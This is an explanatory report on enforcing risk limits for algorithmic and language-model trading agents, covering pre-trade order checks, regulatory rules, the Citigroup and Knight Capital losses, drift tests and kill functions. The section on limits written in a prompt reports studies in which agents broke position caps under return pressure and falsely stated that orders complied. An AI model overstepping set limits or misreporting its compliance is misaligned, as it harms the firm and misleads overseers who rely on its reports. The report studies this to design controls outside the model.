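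Projection gives the strongest guarantee because it applies to every action, even if the policy is poorly trained. For limits on gross exposure and concentration, the guarantee depends only on correct records of positions and prices, while for limits on value at risk or expected shortfall, it also depends on the model used to estimate losses. A price rise can still push an existing position over its cap even when the system places no order.

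*Conformal Risk Certificates for Portfolio Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a system in which a learned policy proposes a portfolio allocation and code applies a minimum cash holding and a turnover limit. The system then compares an estimate of the portfolio's loss with a budget. If the estimate is within the budget, the system trades the allocation unchanged. Otherwise, an optimiser looks for a permitted allocation close to the proposal, slightly favouring current holdings, with two backup optimisers available in case of numerical failure. The budget depends on the estimated losses of reference portfolios, including one with equal weights, rather than on a fixed ceiling. This keeps the limit achievable, but the permitted loss can grow when the whole market becomes riskier.

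Sometimes no portfolio satisfies every limit. After the jump in correlations, the desk would need to sell $141 million to satisfy its value-at-risk limit. If it also had a turnover limit of $20 million a day, no trade could satisfy both. Someone has to decide beforehand which limit to relax, because an optimiser given contradictory limits will fail.

### Limits written in a prompt

Language-model agents often receive their limits as text. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether agents followed such text, although Wang and colleagues cite the trial as evidence that agents often ignore it. The prompts gave advice on position sizing, while the code enforced the 15% cap and blocked trades that an account could not pay for. The agents' losses on Kalshi, one of the two exchanges they used, do not show that they ignored the advice either. Between 71% and 97% of each agent's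 settled positions there were in weather markets, and an agent that forecasts the weather badly can lose money while following all the advice.

Later experiments that counted breaches provide better evidence. In *LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026), five language models traded 17 US shares and six cryptocurrencies with simulated money at live prices for about 30 days. Every four hours, each agent reviewed its portfolio under written rules, including a 15% cap on any one asset. The agents had to list the rules they had checked before trading.

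| Model | Decision rounds that met every hard rule | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.8% | +3.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.7% | +5.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83.4% | +3.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | +5.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 61.3% | +4.4% |

GPT-5.4 broke the 15% cap 31 times per 100 decisions and Qwen3-Max 36 times. They usually took the rule into account but made mistakes when combining existing holdings, new orders and price changes. They also sometimes treated 15% as a target, which left no margin for the price to move. The prompt told agents that profit was their primary mission, so a more cautious prompt might have produced fewer breaches. DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 earned almost the same amount despite very different records of compliance, so the breaches could not be detected from returns alone.

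Newer models also make these errors. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a simulated market where software checked every order and rejected invalid ones. It rejected 8.9% of orders from GPT-6 Astra, 11.5% from Claude Fable and 18.9% from Kimi K3. The prompts had left out some of the information needed to check an order, including the numerical borrowing limit. Adding it made little difference. In the sessions that allowed a comparison, the rejection rates were 7.8% for Astra and 12.3% for Fable. All these rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary days, because the simulation included price jumps of about 15% designed to trigger the rules. Astra's rate was also low partly because it submitted no orders in 42.5% of sessions.

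An agent's written compliance check is poor evidence that its order complies. An older DeepSeek model in the same project noted that a share had risen 15.4%, well beyond the market's 10% daily band, then submitted a sale at that price and wrote that the order complied with all the rules. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) found that placebo feedback could make a trading agent sound more aware of risk.

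A model that is able to obey a risk limit can still break it when given an incentive. Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, gave eight models a portfolio with a position limit. None of the models broke the limit when a user asked them outright to do so, but when the models had only a return target, the share of trades that broke it ranged from 2% for GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 to 94% for a small Qwen model.

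Ling and colleagues then ran each model for 30 periods and raised the return target every ten. No model broke the limit in the first ten periods. The target then rose beyond what any permitted trade could achieve, and the average breach rate over the next ten periods was 87.5%. GPT-5.4, which had seemed nearly perfect in the single-decision test, broke the limit every time. In matched runs where the target stayed at its first level, no model broke the limit. The test is artificial because agents had to either miss the target or break the limit. But trading desks do set targets that turn out to be unreachable, and a compliance test with an easy target would have missed these breaches.

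A second language model cannot dependably replace a coded check. Luo and colleagues asked models to review 256 recorded orders, half of which the software had rejected. Claude Fable approved 6% of the rejected orders when it saw only the rules, the account and the order. It approved 15% when it also saw the trader's explanation, and 2% when it also had explicit instructions to check. All the rejected orders that the models approved broke limits on cash, holdings or borrowing, and checking those limits requires arithmetic on the account.

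### Which limits to enforce outside the model

Training is good enough for limits that a firm can tolerate exceeding occasionally, such as average turnover, typical volatility or a preference for spreading positions. For these limits, a strategy trained with a multiplier can earn more than one held to a strict cap, as it did in the example.

Limits on gross exposure, net exposure, concentration and borrowing need to be enforced by code that the model cannot change, using the firm's own records of positions and unfilled orders. A breach of these limits can be very costly, and a short program can check them exactly. No penalty, multiplier or prompt in the evidence above offers the same assurance, and in the data-fault example, penalties and multipliers fail when the firm most needs the limit. Strict caps can also reduce profit. In the example, the $0.5 million cap halves expected profit on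 strong days, from $2,000 to $1,000, and Zhang and colleagues concede that their 15% cap may hold back an agent that is rightly confident.

Value at risk and expected shortfall should also be calculated outside the policy. The estimates can still be wrong, and the fixed cap on gross exposure protects the firm when they are. If the firm holds $180 million of shares, each with a daily volatility of 2%, value at risk cannot exceed about $8.4 million even if all 200 stocks move together, although it would double if volatility did.

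Training is still useful once these outside limits are in place. The options-hedging system in *Tail-Safe Hedging* (2025) trains its policy on expected shortfall and passes every action through a safety filter in both training and use, so the policy learns under the limits it will face later. The system also logs which limit was tightest, so staff can see when the policy relies on the filter to keep its trades within bounds.

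## Checking each order before it reaches the market

The order gate applies the firm's outside limits to every order just before it leaves. It can only limit how much the system trades, how fast and at what price, and does not test whether the forecast behind the order is good. If a fault reversed the sign of the desk's forecast, the system would sell $0.9 million of the share instead of buying it, and the order would pass because its price and size would be normal.

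### The six checks

European rules list the first five checks in the table. The UK version of RTS 6 sets them out in its chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems*, which also requires limits based on the firm's capital, the sixth check.

| Check | What it reads | When it rejects an order | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price collar | The order's price and a reference price, such as the last trade | The two differ by more than a set percentage | A misplaced decimal point or a stale price |
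| Maximum order value | Price × quantity | The value exceeds a cap | An extra zero, or dollars entered as shares |
| Maximum order volume | The number of shares, sometimes compared with daily volume | The number exceeds a cap | An order too large for a thinly traded share |
| Message limit | The count of new, changed and cancelled orders in a period | The count exceeds a cap | A loop that keeps sending and cancelling orders |
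| Repeated-execution throttle | The number of times a strategy has executed | The count reaches a preset number, and the system stays off until a designated person restarts it | A strategy that repeats a trade it has already made |
| Credit or capital threshold | Exposure from trades and unfilled orders | The order would take the total above the limit | Many acceptable orders that add up to too much |

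The checks overlap, but each catches errors that others miss. The SEC's notice in the Federal Register gives the example of a trader who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but enters 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so a value cap would not catch the mistake, but a price collar would. A $100,000 order for a five-cent stock could pass both checks and still be for 2 million shares, perhaps more than are usually traded in a day.

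A price collar that uses the last trade as its reference moves with the price, so a long run of child orders can push the price a long way without any one of them breaching the collar. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees US brokers, suggests also comparing later child orders with the market price at the time the first one was sent.

The other weakness is that a market order has no price to check. The *Final Notice* (2024) on Citigroup from the PRA, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms, describes an example from May 2018. A client wanted to move 3.5 million shares from another bank to Citigroup, which planned to buy and sell the same number at the closing price. The exchange rejected the purchase because it exceeded a €20 million limit on single orders. Staff split the purchase in two and bid for 2 million shares in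 the closing auction with no price limit. Only afterwards did they notice that the exchange had also rejected the matching sale. The purchase pushed up the closing price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

A message limit slows a faulty algorithm but doesn't cap how much it can buy. In another SEC example, an algorithm sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, and nobody notices for two minutes. By then it has sent $720 million of orders. A limit of 50 messages a second would have cut that to $36 million, still more than a third of the example desk's capital.

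The throttle guards against a different kind of loop. If fill reports stop reaching the desk's trading system, it can buy $0.9 million worth of shares, still record a holding of zero, and keep repeating the purchase. Each order is the right size. A throttle set at three executions stops the system at $2.7 million. A capital threshold might stop it too, but not if it counts only fills reported by the same broken feed.

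For this reason the SEC wants brokers to count orders when they are entered, not when they fill. RTS 6 likewise requires firms to include every order in their limits immediately. Some strategies cancel most of their orders. For these, the SEC lets a broker count an open order at less than its full value, based on a model of how likely the order is to trade, as long as the broker keeps checking the model's accuracy.

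Trading venues run their own price collars and size limits, as the FCA Handbook's *Pre-trade and post-trade controls* requires in the UK. ESMA says firms should not rely on these controls alone. One good reason is that a venue cannot add up the orders a firm sends elsewhere.

### A unit error in 900 pieces

Suppose the desk's system decides to buy $0.9 million of the share, but a software fault turns that into an order for 0.9 million shares. At $50 each, the order is worth $45 million and equals 22.5% of a normal day's volume. The square-root formula with a constant of 1 gives a price increase of about 0.95% from buying that many shares. The forecast gain is 0.2%, so the expected loss is about $340,000.

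The execution algorithm splits the order into 900 child orders of $50,000, which all pass because the gate caps each child order at $100,000. If the gate also caps the desk's cumulative orders in the share at $2 million, it stops the buying after 40 child orders. That happens about 17 minutes into the day if the algorithm spaces the orders evenly. The desk then holds roughly twice what it wanted. At that size the expected impact equals the forecast gain, so the desk expects to break even.

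ESMA does not accept a check on child orders alone. It expects firms to apply value or volume limits to the parent order and to each child order, and to check that the child orders together do not exceed the parent. Which check works depends on where the fault occurs:

| Check | Fault occurs before the parent order is created, so the parent says $45 million | Fault occurs in the execution algorithm, so the parent says $0.9 million |
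|---|---|---|
| $100,000 cap on each child order | Passes all 900 | Passes all 900 |
| $2 million cap on the parent order | Rejects it before any trading | Passes it |
| Child orders may not exceed the parent's value | Passes all 900 | Stops after 18, at $0.9 million |
| $2 million cap on cumulative orders | Stops after 40 | Stops after 40 |

The fixed cumulative cap is the only check in the table that works in both cases, though the other checks on the total stop the error sooner when they work. The cap should cover all of the desk's orders in the share that day. If the count restarted with each parent order, a system that kept creating new parents could get around the cap.

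### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Someone at Citigroup's London securities business made a similar mistake on 2 May 2022. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's notice describe the incident in unusual detail. Neither mentions a learned model, but the orders went through the same kinds of check that a model's orders would.

After a client asked to sell futures on a world share index, a Citigroup trader wanted to hedge part of the bank's exposure by selling $58 million of European shares. The tool that the trader might have used to build the basket was unavailable, and the trader entered the order directly, typing 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. The system treated this as 58 million units of an index that stood at about $7,684 and created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

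The trader checked the total in a field that normally shows the value of the basket. But the price feed for that field was down, and the system had substituted a price of −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the true value.

A pop-up window then listed 711 warnings but showed only the first 18 unless the trader scrolled down. Sixty-five came from hard blocks and the rest from soft blocks. The trader overrode all the soft blocks at once without reading the full list. One of them applied to baskets worth more than $100 million. Its warning was at the bottom of the list and showed only that the value could not be found, because the price data were missing. A final window gave the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

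| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket the trader meant to sell | – | $58 million |
| Basket the system created | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks in the order-entry system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the algorithmic trading system because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Sent to a VWAP algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after they began to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
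| Sold before the trader cancelled | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The algorithm was spreading its sales over the day, which helped limit the total to $1.4 billion, 24 times the intended amount, in the 14 minutes before the trader cancelled the order. The trader discovered the error while checking a colleague's booking on a risk screen. The algorithm had generated 284 alerts about large orders, but the staff covering for its usual monitoring team had not escalated them. A second monitoring team sent its first email 20 minutes after the cancellation.

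An index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. The FCA fined it £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA, says this was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

Citigroup's London desk lacked two hard blocks, either of which would have stopped the entire basket, according to the FCA. The first was a cap on a basket's total value, which the New York desk had used since 2013. The second was a cap on each order at 95% of the share's average daily volume, which Citigroup applied to orders sent directly to exchanges but not to those sent through its algorithms. The London desk did cap the value of each order, but the $2 billion limit was too high to be effective.

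Within two weeks Citigroup added both missing blocks and lowered the $2 billion cap to $250 million. The new cap on baskets was $4 billion, which is very loose for a small hedge. A trader who made the same mistake while trying to sell $500,000 would create a basket of about $3.8 billion, with an average order of $11 million. That would pass both value caps, though the volume cap might reject some of the orders.

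### Who can override or change a block

After a flash crash hit Nordic markets on the day of Citigroup's error, ESMA and national regulators reviewed firms' pre-trade controls. In 2024 they found that most firms had these controls, but that practices often differed and were not always robust. ESMA responded to those findings with a briefing in February 2026.

ESMA treats hard blocks as mandatory and strongly recommends soft blocks. Traders may not get around a hard block by splitting a rejected order into smaller ones, or override it with someone else's consent, unless the firm has first reviewed the limit thoroughly. Risk management and compliance staff must take part in any change to the limit. RTS 6 does allow a firm to release a particular blocked order in exceptional circumstances, if risk management verifies it and a designated person authorises it.

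Citigroup's case shows why firms need such rules. The PRA found that the bank's equity derivatives traders changed one maximum-value limit 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the approval that bank policy required.

ESMA recommends that traders have to take a deliberate step to override a soft block, such as re-entering the order's terms. It also says that repeated soft blocks should alert monitoring staff. FINRA suggests that staff record why they released each order and that a supervisor review those reasons separately.

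This advice assumes that a trader is present. If software sends orders unattended, the firm has to decide whether a soft block holds the order until a person releases it or lets it through and alerts someone. If the order is held, the forecast may be out of date by the time someone releases it. The firm should not let the trading model release its own held orders, because the fault that produced a bad order could also lead the model to approve it.

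### Setting and testing the limits

ESMA expects firms to document how they set each limit and to support it with quantitative data. When setting limits, firms should consider the instruments, venues, volatility, liquidity, their risk tolerance, and the full range of signals that can reach their trading algorithms, including those from neural networks and generative AI.

The example desk's most profitable order, as calculated earlier, rises from $2.0 million for a forecast of 0.3% to $5.6 million for 0.5%. If the model has never forecast more than 0.3%, a $2 million cap will never have rejected an order. But unless the developers limited the model's output, unusual data could still produce a forecast of 0.5%, or even 20%. The desk should work out the largest order that any output could produce and check that the gate would stop it, because a limit set only from past orders might not.

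A tight cap also rejects some good trades. If a 0.5% forecast is correct, the best order has an expected profit of about $9,300, while an order cut to $2 million has an expected profit of $6,000. The cap therefore costs the desk about $3,300 per trade, or the whole $9,300 if nobody resubmits a smaller order. Stopping the unit error saves about $340,000, so the cap breaks even if it prevents one such error for every 100 or so good trades it rejects, or every 36 if none are resubmitted. A firm that knows roughly how often its software fails can use this kind of comparison to choose a limit.

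Limits set for another firm may be useless to the desk. Its mistaken $45 million order would not have triggered even Citigroup's soft blocks, which warned about orders above $50 million or 30% of daily volume. Even a well-chosen cap misses moderate errors. If the desk's forecast is 40% too high, the resulting order is about $1.7 million, which passes the $2 million cap.

ESMA also expects firms to count how often each control triggers. These counts are hard to interpret alone, because a limit that never triggers may be well chosen or far too loose. Citigroup had a control that suspended an order if the share price moved by a set percentage after the order arrived. In March 2020 the bank raised this percentage from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made markets volatile, and then did not review it for more than two years. On the day of the error, the control suspended only eight orders. FINRA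 recommends procedures that return temporarily raised credit limits to their original values, and the same practice would have helped Citigroup.

A firm can check whether a limit is too loose by sending known errors through a test copy of the gate and counting how many get through. These errors might include an extra zero, a duplicate order or dollars entered in place of shares. The firm can also run genuine past orders through the same copy to see how many good trades the limit would reject.

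At a minimum, ESMA expects firms to test the controls before using them, after any major change to the algorithm that runs them, and after an event that suggests they may not work. It also considers it good practice to test them after every recalibration. Changes to the trading model need further tests, which a later section covers.

The PRA criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately and never following orders through the whole chain. Testing the chain with the price feed switched off would also make sense. FINRA suggests having substitute prices ready, such as the previous day's close. Without a usable substitute, the gate should reject the order, since it cannot calculate the order's value.

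ESMA wants firms to write hard blocks into the code where possible, but it also considers it good practice to update pre-trade controls during the day as market conditions change. A firm can do both by setting a fixed outer limit that the learned model cannot change and adjusting a tighter limit within it.

### The US rule and "direct and exclusive control"

The US rule, Rule 15c3-5, covers individual checks in less detail. Besides the credit and capital thresholds mentioned earlier, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires controls against wrong prices, wrong sizes and duplicate orders. Firms must also look for erroneous orders "over a short period of time", but the rule does not name a message limit or a throttle. Neither this rule nor RTS 6 gives a number for any limit.

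If the example desk belonged to a hedge fund that reached the exchange through a broker, the broker would have to run its own checks on every order, however good the fund's gate was. The broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. In Europe, the risk management function leads an annual self-assessment, and senior management approves it.

*Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) gives the SEC staff's interpretation of the rule. A broker may not send a bad order and then try to cancel it, because the order could trade first. The broker should be able to show why it chose a threshold and how that threshold meaningfully limits its exposure. The broker may change a threshold after the gate has blocked an order if the circumstances justify the change and it records the reasons. FINRA reports that some firms change thresholds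 during the day without adequate procedures for approving or reversing the changes.

The rule also requires the controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". According to the SEC, this means that the broker's staff must be able to monitor the controls in real time, and only they may adjust them. The SEC introduced the requirement to stop brokers from relying on customers to control their own orders. A broker can use software from an exchange or another supplier that is independent of the customer, but it must investigate how the software works and set the limits itself. FINRA has found firms that let an exchange choose the limits. Brokers can hand some regulatory checks to a customer that is also a registered broker, but they cannot hand over financial checks.

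A trading agent should not have a password or software permission that lets it change its own limits, because the SEC expects the broker's staff to make any changes. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026) reports that an SEC proposal to repeal other trading rules would also amend the rule that governs these limits, but only to make it consistent with the repeal.

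### Checking orders by proof

Some developers want stronger assurance than ordinary code gives, especially for agents built on language models. *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, April 2026) proposes letting such agents trade only when software can prove that the order obeys the firm's rules. It uses Lean 4, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, in which a small program called the kernel checks each proof.

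Compliance staff write a limit in English, for example that no trade may exceed 10% of the firm's available daily capital. Aristotle, a theorem-proving model from Harmonic AI, translates the limit into Lean. When the agent proposes a trade, other software intercepts it, looks up facts such as the available capital, and writes a statement that the order satisfies every limit. If Lean's kernel accepts a proof of the statement, the order goes ahead. Otherwise the software blocks the order and records the reason.

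Rashie gives a checking time of about five microseconds, but that figure comes from Amazon's tests of Cedar, a language for access permissions. Rashie reports no tests of the trading gate itself.

"Exclusive control" in the US rule concerns who monitors and adjusts the check, so a broker whose own staff run an imperfect filter still has it. A broker that let a customer change the limits in a Lean gate would not, even if the proofs were sound. Rashie misreads the term in arguing that a second language model used as a filter would fail the rule because a filter that blocks 99.9% of bad orders can still miss one. The rule's standard for effectiveness is "reasonably designed", and the SEC already accepts probability models for one part of the calculation, the discount on open orders. The SEC adopted the rule in 2010, before the $440 million Knight Capital loss in 2012 that Rashie says prompted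 it.

A firm would still struggle to defend a language model as its only check on a numerical limit, because exact code is easy to write and run, and the experiment by Luo and colleagues showed that it is more reliable. A filter that misses one bad order may also miss every copy of it that a faulty algorithm sends, so a 99.9% success rate in testing does not mean that the filter would block 99.9% of a runaway algorithm's orders.

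Lean would prevent such lapses on any rule it checks, but the rule itself may be incomplete. With $100 million of capital, the 10% rule limits each trade to $10 million, so it would block the desk's mistaken $45 million parent order. But if the gate checked only child orders, it would prove that each of the 900 was within the limit and let them all through.

Rashie acknowledges that the translation can also go wrong. "Available daily capital" could mean capital at the start of the day or capital the firm has not yet spent. Ten purchases at the limit would use all $100 million under the first meaning and about $65 million under the second. Lean would accept either version, so a person has to check that the translation matches what the firm meant. Rashie also worries that an attacker could manipulate the translation, and proposes running the software in a sandbox, an isolated environment that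 limits the damage hostile code can do. A sandbox would not stop a bad order that the gate had approved, because the system is designed to send approved orders to the market.

A proof is also only as reliable as the data it uses. If the system recorded the firm's capital as $1 billion instead of $100 million, the mistaken $45 million order would be less than 10% of capital. If Citigroup's faulty field had fed a Lean gate, the gate could have proved that −$58 million was below any cap the bank might have set. Even with correct data, the gate would still have let $196 billion of orders through under Citigroup's actual limits, because they included no hard cap on the basket.

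A proof adds little to a simple limit check, since ordinary code can compare two numbers just as well. Lean would be more useful for checking the gate's design before the firm relies on it. Amazon used Lean to prove that in Cedar a rule forbidding an action always overrides a rule permitting it, regardless of the order in which the software reads them. A trading firm could try to prove that no sequence of child orders can exceed its cumulative cap, including orders that arrive at the same moment or after a restart, which ordinary tests can easily miss. The firm would still have to choose the cap and supply the right prices and positions.

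## Monitoring live trading and stopping it

An order can pass every check and still come from a strategy that has stopped working, or from a fault that keeps producing acceptable orders. A firm finds these problems by monitoring what happens after it sends orders. It then has to stop trading without leaving itself worse off.

### What to watch

| Quantity | Compare it with | What a gap may mean |
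|---|---|---|
| Position in each share | The broker's or venue's record of fills | Lost fill reports, or orders missing from the desk's own records |
| Rejected orders | The usual number | A sizing fault, wrong account data or a bad software release |
| Slippage, the difference between the price when the parent order began and the average price paid | The cost model's forecast | An impact estimate that is too low, or a thinner market |
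| Age of each input | A maximum age | A frozen or disconnected data feed |
| Forecast errors | Errors on data held back from training | Drift |
| Losses | The loss limit | Any of the above, or bad luck |

Some of these comparisons show immediately whether something is wrong. If the desk buys 17,800 shares and its system still shows none, a single check of the broker's record reveals the fault before the system repeats the purchase.

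Slippage takes longer to interpret. During an order that takes an hour, the share price typically moves about 0.8% for unrelated reasons, while the order's forecast impact is only 0.133%. The desk would need about 140 orders to show, at two standard errors, that its costs had doubled. A desk trading 200 different stocks could collect them in a day, provided it subtracts the market's overall movement from each result.

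Stale inputs can be expensive even when the rest of the system works. In October 2011, Knight, a large US broker, tested its disaster recovery over a weekend. One of its desks kept using the test data to generate quotes on Monday morning, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million, according to the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data. Checking timestamps catches most old data, but a faulty feed can put a new timestamp on an old price, so important prices also need a second source.

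### Detecting drift

A run of poor results may be drift or chance. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up shortfalls until chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Applied to daily profit, it works like this:

1. Start with S = 0.
2. After each day, compute z = (expected profit − actual profit) ÷ the usual standard deviation of daily profit.
3. Replace S with S + z − k, or with zero if that is negative.
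4. If S exceeds h, raise an alarm. Otherwise, wait for the next day.

The allowance k is usually half the shortfall the firm wants to detect. It pulls S back towards zero while the model is working. Raising h makes false alarms rarer but delays the detection of real drift.

Suppose the forecasts behind the desk's 200 positions become worthless overnight. Expected profit falls by $1,780 per position, or $356,000 a day in total. That is 1.4 standard deviations of daily profit if the shares move independently, but only 0.18 if every pair has a correlation of 0.3. For a strategy that trades just one of the shares, it is 0.1. A standard approximation for bell-curve returns gives these average delays, in trading days, before the alarm:

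| Average time between false alarms | One share | 200 shares, correlation 0.3 | 200 independent shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 108 | 67 | 5 |
| 4 years | 243 | 127 | 6 |
| 10 years | 370 | 175 | 7 |

With correlated shares, the desk can trade on worthless forecasts for half a year before the test detects the failure. If it repeats these trades each day, it loses about $237,000 a day in impact costs, or $30 million over 127 days. Accepting a false alarm every year instead of every four years would cut detection time by 60 days and losses by about $14 million. It would also add three false alarms every four years, which would together cost about $3.5 million in lost profit if each paused trading for ten days. On these figures, the more sensitive setting saves money if the forecasts fail more often than about once in 16 years.

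The desk can cut the delay from 127 days to less than a week by subtracting the movement that all the shares have in common and applying the test to what remains. A leftover correlation of only 0.02 would lengthen the delay to about 17 days.

A drawdown limit caps losses, but it is a poor substitute for a drift test because reaching it is weak evidence that the model has failed. The calculation is the same as the drift test's, except that it includes no allowance and does not subtract expected profit. With a correlation of 0.3, a $5 million drawdown limit would trigger after about 16 days on average if the forecasts were good, and after about 10 days if they were worthless.

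Real returns are harder to test than this example suggests, because volatility comes in bursts and false alarms will too. A sensitive rule can stop trading too often. Sanderink's gate, which also relied on a model's realised results, kept the strategy out of the market almost half the time and gave little protection. A firm should choose h by replaying the test on its own history, including turbulent periods when the model worked.

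### Five seconds for the alert

Software faults can cause damage in seconds. Under RTS 6, the European Commission requires both the trader in charge of an algorithm and the firm's risk management function, or a separate risk control function, to monitor algorithmic trading in real time whenever the firm is sending orders. The risk function must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge the trader's decisions. ESMA does not count the head of the trading desk as independent. It also excludes the IT department, because IT staff lack the powers and tools to challenge a trader.

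Article 16 requires alerts within five seconds of the event. Staff must then act "as soon as possible", with no fixed deadline.

Suppose a faulty system sends ten $100,000 orders a second. It has sent $5 million of orders when the alert arrives after five seconds, and $65 million if a person takes another minute to stop it. The previous section's $2 million cap on cumulative orders in one share would stop it after two seconds if every order were for the same share. If the system spread its orders over 200 shares, the same cap would allow $400 million. The firm therefore also needs a cap on total exposure that takes effect automatically.

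Article 12 requires a firm to have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all venues. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. The European Commission explains in its introduction to the rules that cancelling orders cannot be effective without this knowledge. A firm that cannot tell which orders came from which algorithm has to cancel all of them to stop one algorithm.

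An algorithm can keep sending orders after its existing ones are cancelled. Article 14 separately requires arrangements for shutting down the algorithm without creating disorderly trading and for managing any remaining orders and positions. Compliance staff must either have access to the kill function or always be able to reach someone who does.

Firms must also test each year whether their monitoring and kill functions can withstand market stress, including message and trading volumes twice their highest levels of the past six months. If a supplier runs the algorithm, ESMA expects the firm to be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. For an agent built on a supplier's language model, the simplest way is to block its orders at the firm's own gate, whereas an instruction to stop trading would work only if the agent obeyed it.

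### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight's large loss came from a router called SMARS, which split parent orders into child orders and sent them to trading venues. The router used fixed rules, not a learned model, but a learned model's orders could pass through the same kind of software. The SEC's order traces the failure back nine years.

In 2003 Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. A counter had stopped Power Peg from sending child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS and did not retest Power Peg. After the move, the counter would no longer stop Power Peg from sending orders.

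In July 2012, Knight prepared for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders. Knight's developers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the yes/no setting that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July, Knight installed the code on its eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one and nobody checked the work.

The first signs were 97 emails that an internal system sent to staff between about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August and the market open at 9:30. The emails referred to SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

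After the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the reused setting started Power Peg. While processing 212 small customer orders, SMARS sent millions of child orders in about 45 minutes, which led to over 4 million trades totaling more than 397 million shares. In 37 of the 154 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading volume while the price moved by more than 10%.

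Senior staff saw a large position building at the open, but their monitoring tool could not stop orders. It gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when volumes were high. The position was in an account that held trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly trace its source.

Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technology staff tried to find the problem while SMARS kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and orders reaching those servers then started Power Peg there too.

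By the end, Knight was long about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and short about $3.15 billion in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million, somewhat above the $440 million Rashie gives. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement in its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

| Missing check | What Knight had | What the check could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Retest old code after changing it | No written requirement | Found the missing counter in 2005 |
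| Have a second person check each installation | No such requirement for SMARS | Found the missed server before trading began |
| Treat the error messages as alerts | 97 emails that nobody acted on | Given up to 89 minutes' warning |
| Compare orders leaving SMARS with those entering it | No adequate check | Stopped the child orders once each parent was full |
| Block orders when exposure exceeds a limit | A $2 million limit on the account, with no link to order entry | Stopped the trading almost at once |
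| Set rules for disconnecting a faulty system | No procedure | Shortened the 45 minutes |

The first three checks could have prevented the failure, but each depends on people doing careful work before anything has gone wrong. The exposure limit would have worked whatever the cause. Knight's net positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, an automatic $2 million limit would have triggered in about a second. Knight already had automatic shutdowns based on profits and losses for some strategies in one trading group. A price collar was also in place, but it did not apply to the 212 orders because Knight had received them before the market opened.

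The SEC also criticised Knight for responding too narrowly to earlier incidents. After the $7.5 million loss in 2011, Knight added checks to the system that had failed but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

### Ways to stop

Blocking SMARS from sending more orders would have limited Knight's loss, but neither that nor cancelling unexecuted orders would have closed the positions Knight had already taken.

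Stopping can increase risk. Suppose the desk hedges its $180 million portfolio by selling index futures that exactly match the shares' common movement. With a correlation of 0.3, the hedge reduces value at risk from $4.6 million to about $0.5 million. If someone uses the kill function after the desk buys the shares but before it sells the futures, the desk has about nine times the risk it intended.

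Shutting down an algorithm can also hurt other traders. In the order book from the first section, sellers offered 3,000 shares at $50.01 and 5,000 at $50.02. If one firm's algorithm had placed all those offers and then shut down, the best offer would rise to $50.03 and the spread would double. The effect would be larger if several firms withdrew at the same time.

A firm therefore needs more than one way to stop trading. The table compares four, using the example of the faulty system that bought $65 million of shares before anyone intervened. It assumes that every order was for the same $50 share.

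| Response | What happens to the position | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel all unexecuted orders | It stays at $65 million, and grows if the system can still send orders | Cancels hedges along with faulty orders |
| Freeze new risk, allowing only orders that shrink a position | It stays at $65 million until someone decides to sell | A wrong position record can let through an order that adds risk |
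| Reduce positions by a simple rule, such as selling 10% of normal daily volume | It falls to zero in just over three days | Sells at poor prices, possibly because of a false alarm |
| Hand over to a fallback strategy | A simpler program hedges or sells it | The fallback may share the original fault |

The best choice depends on what went wrong. A drift alarm is a reason to doubt the forecasts but not the records, so it is usually enough to stop taking on new risk while staff investigate. Selling the 200 positions and buying them back after a false alarm would cost about $475,000 in market impact.

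No forecast justifies the $65 million position, and the case for selling it is stronger. Under the square-root formula, selling it all in a day would cost about $740,000. Holding it for that day would carry a 1% chance of losing $3 million or more. If the desk's records disagree with the broker's, the desk should block every order until staff find the right figure, because even an order meant to reduce a position could increase it.

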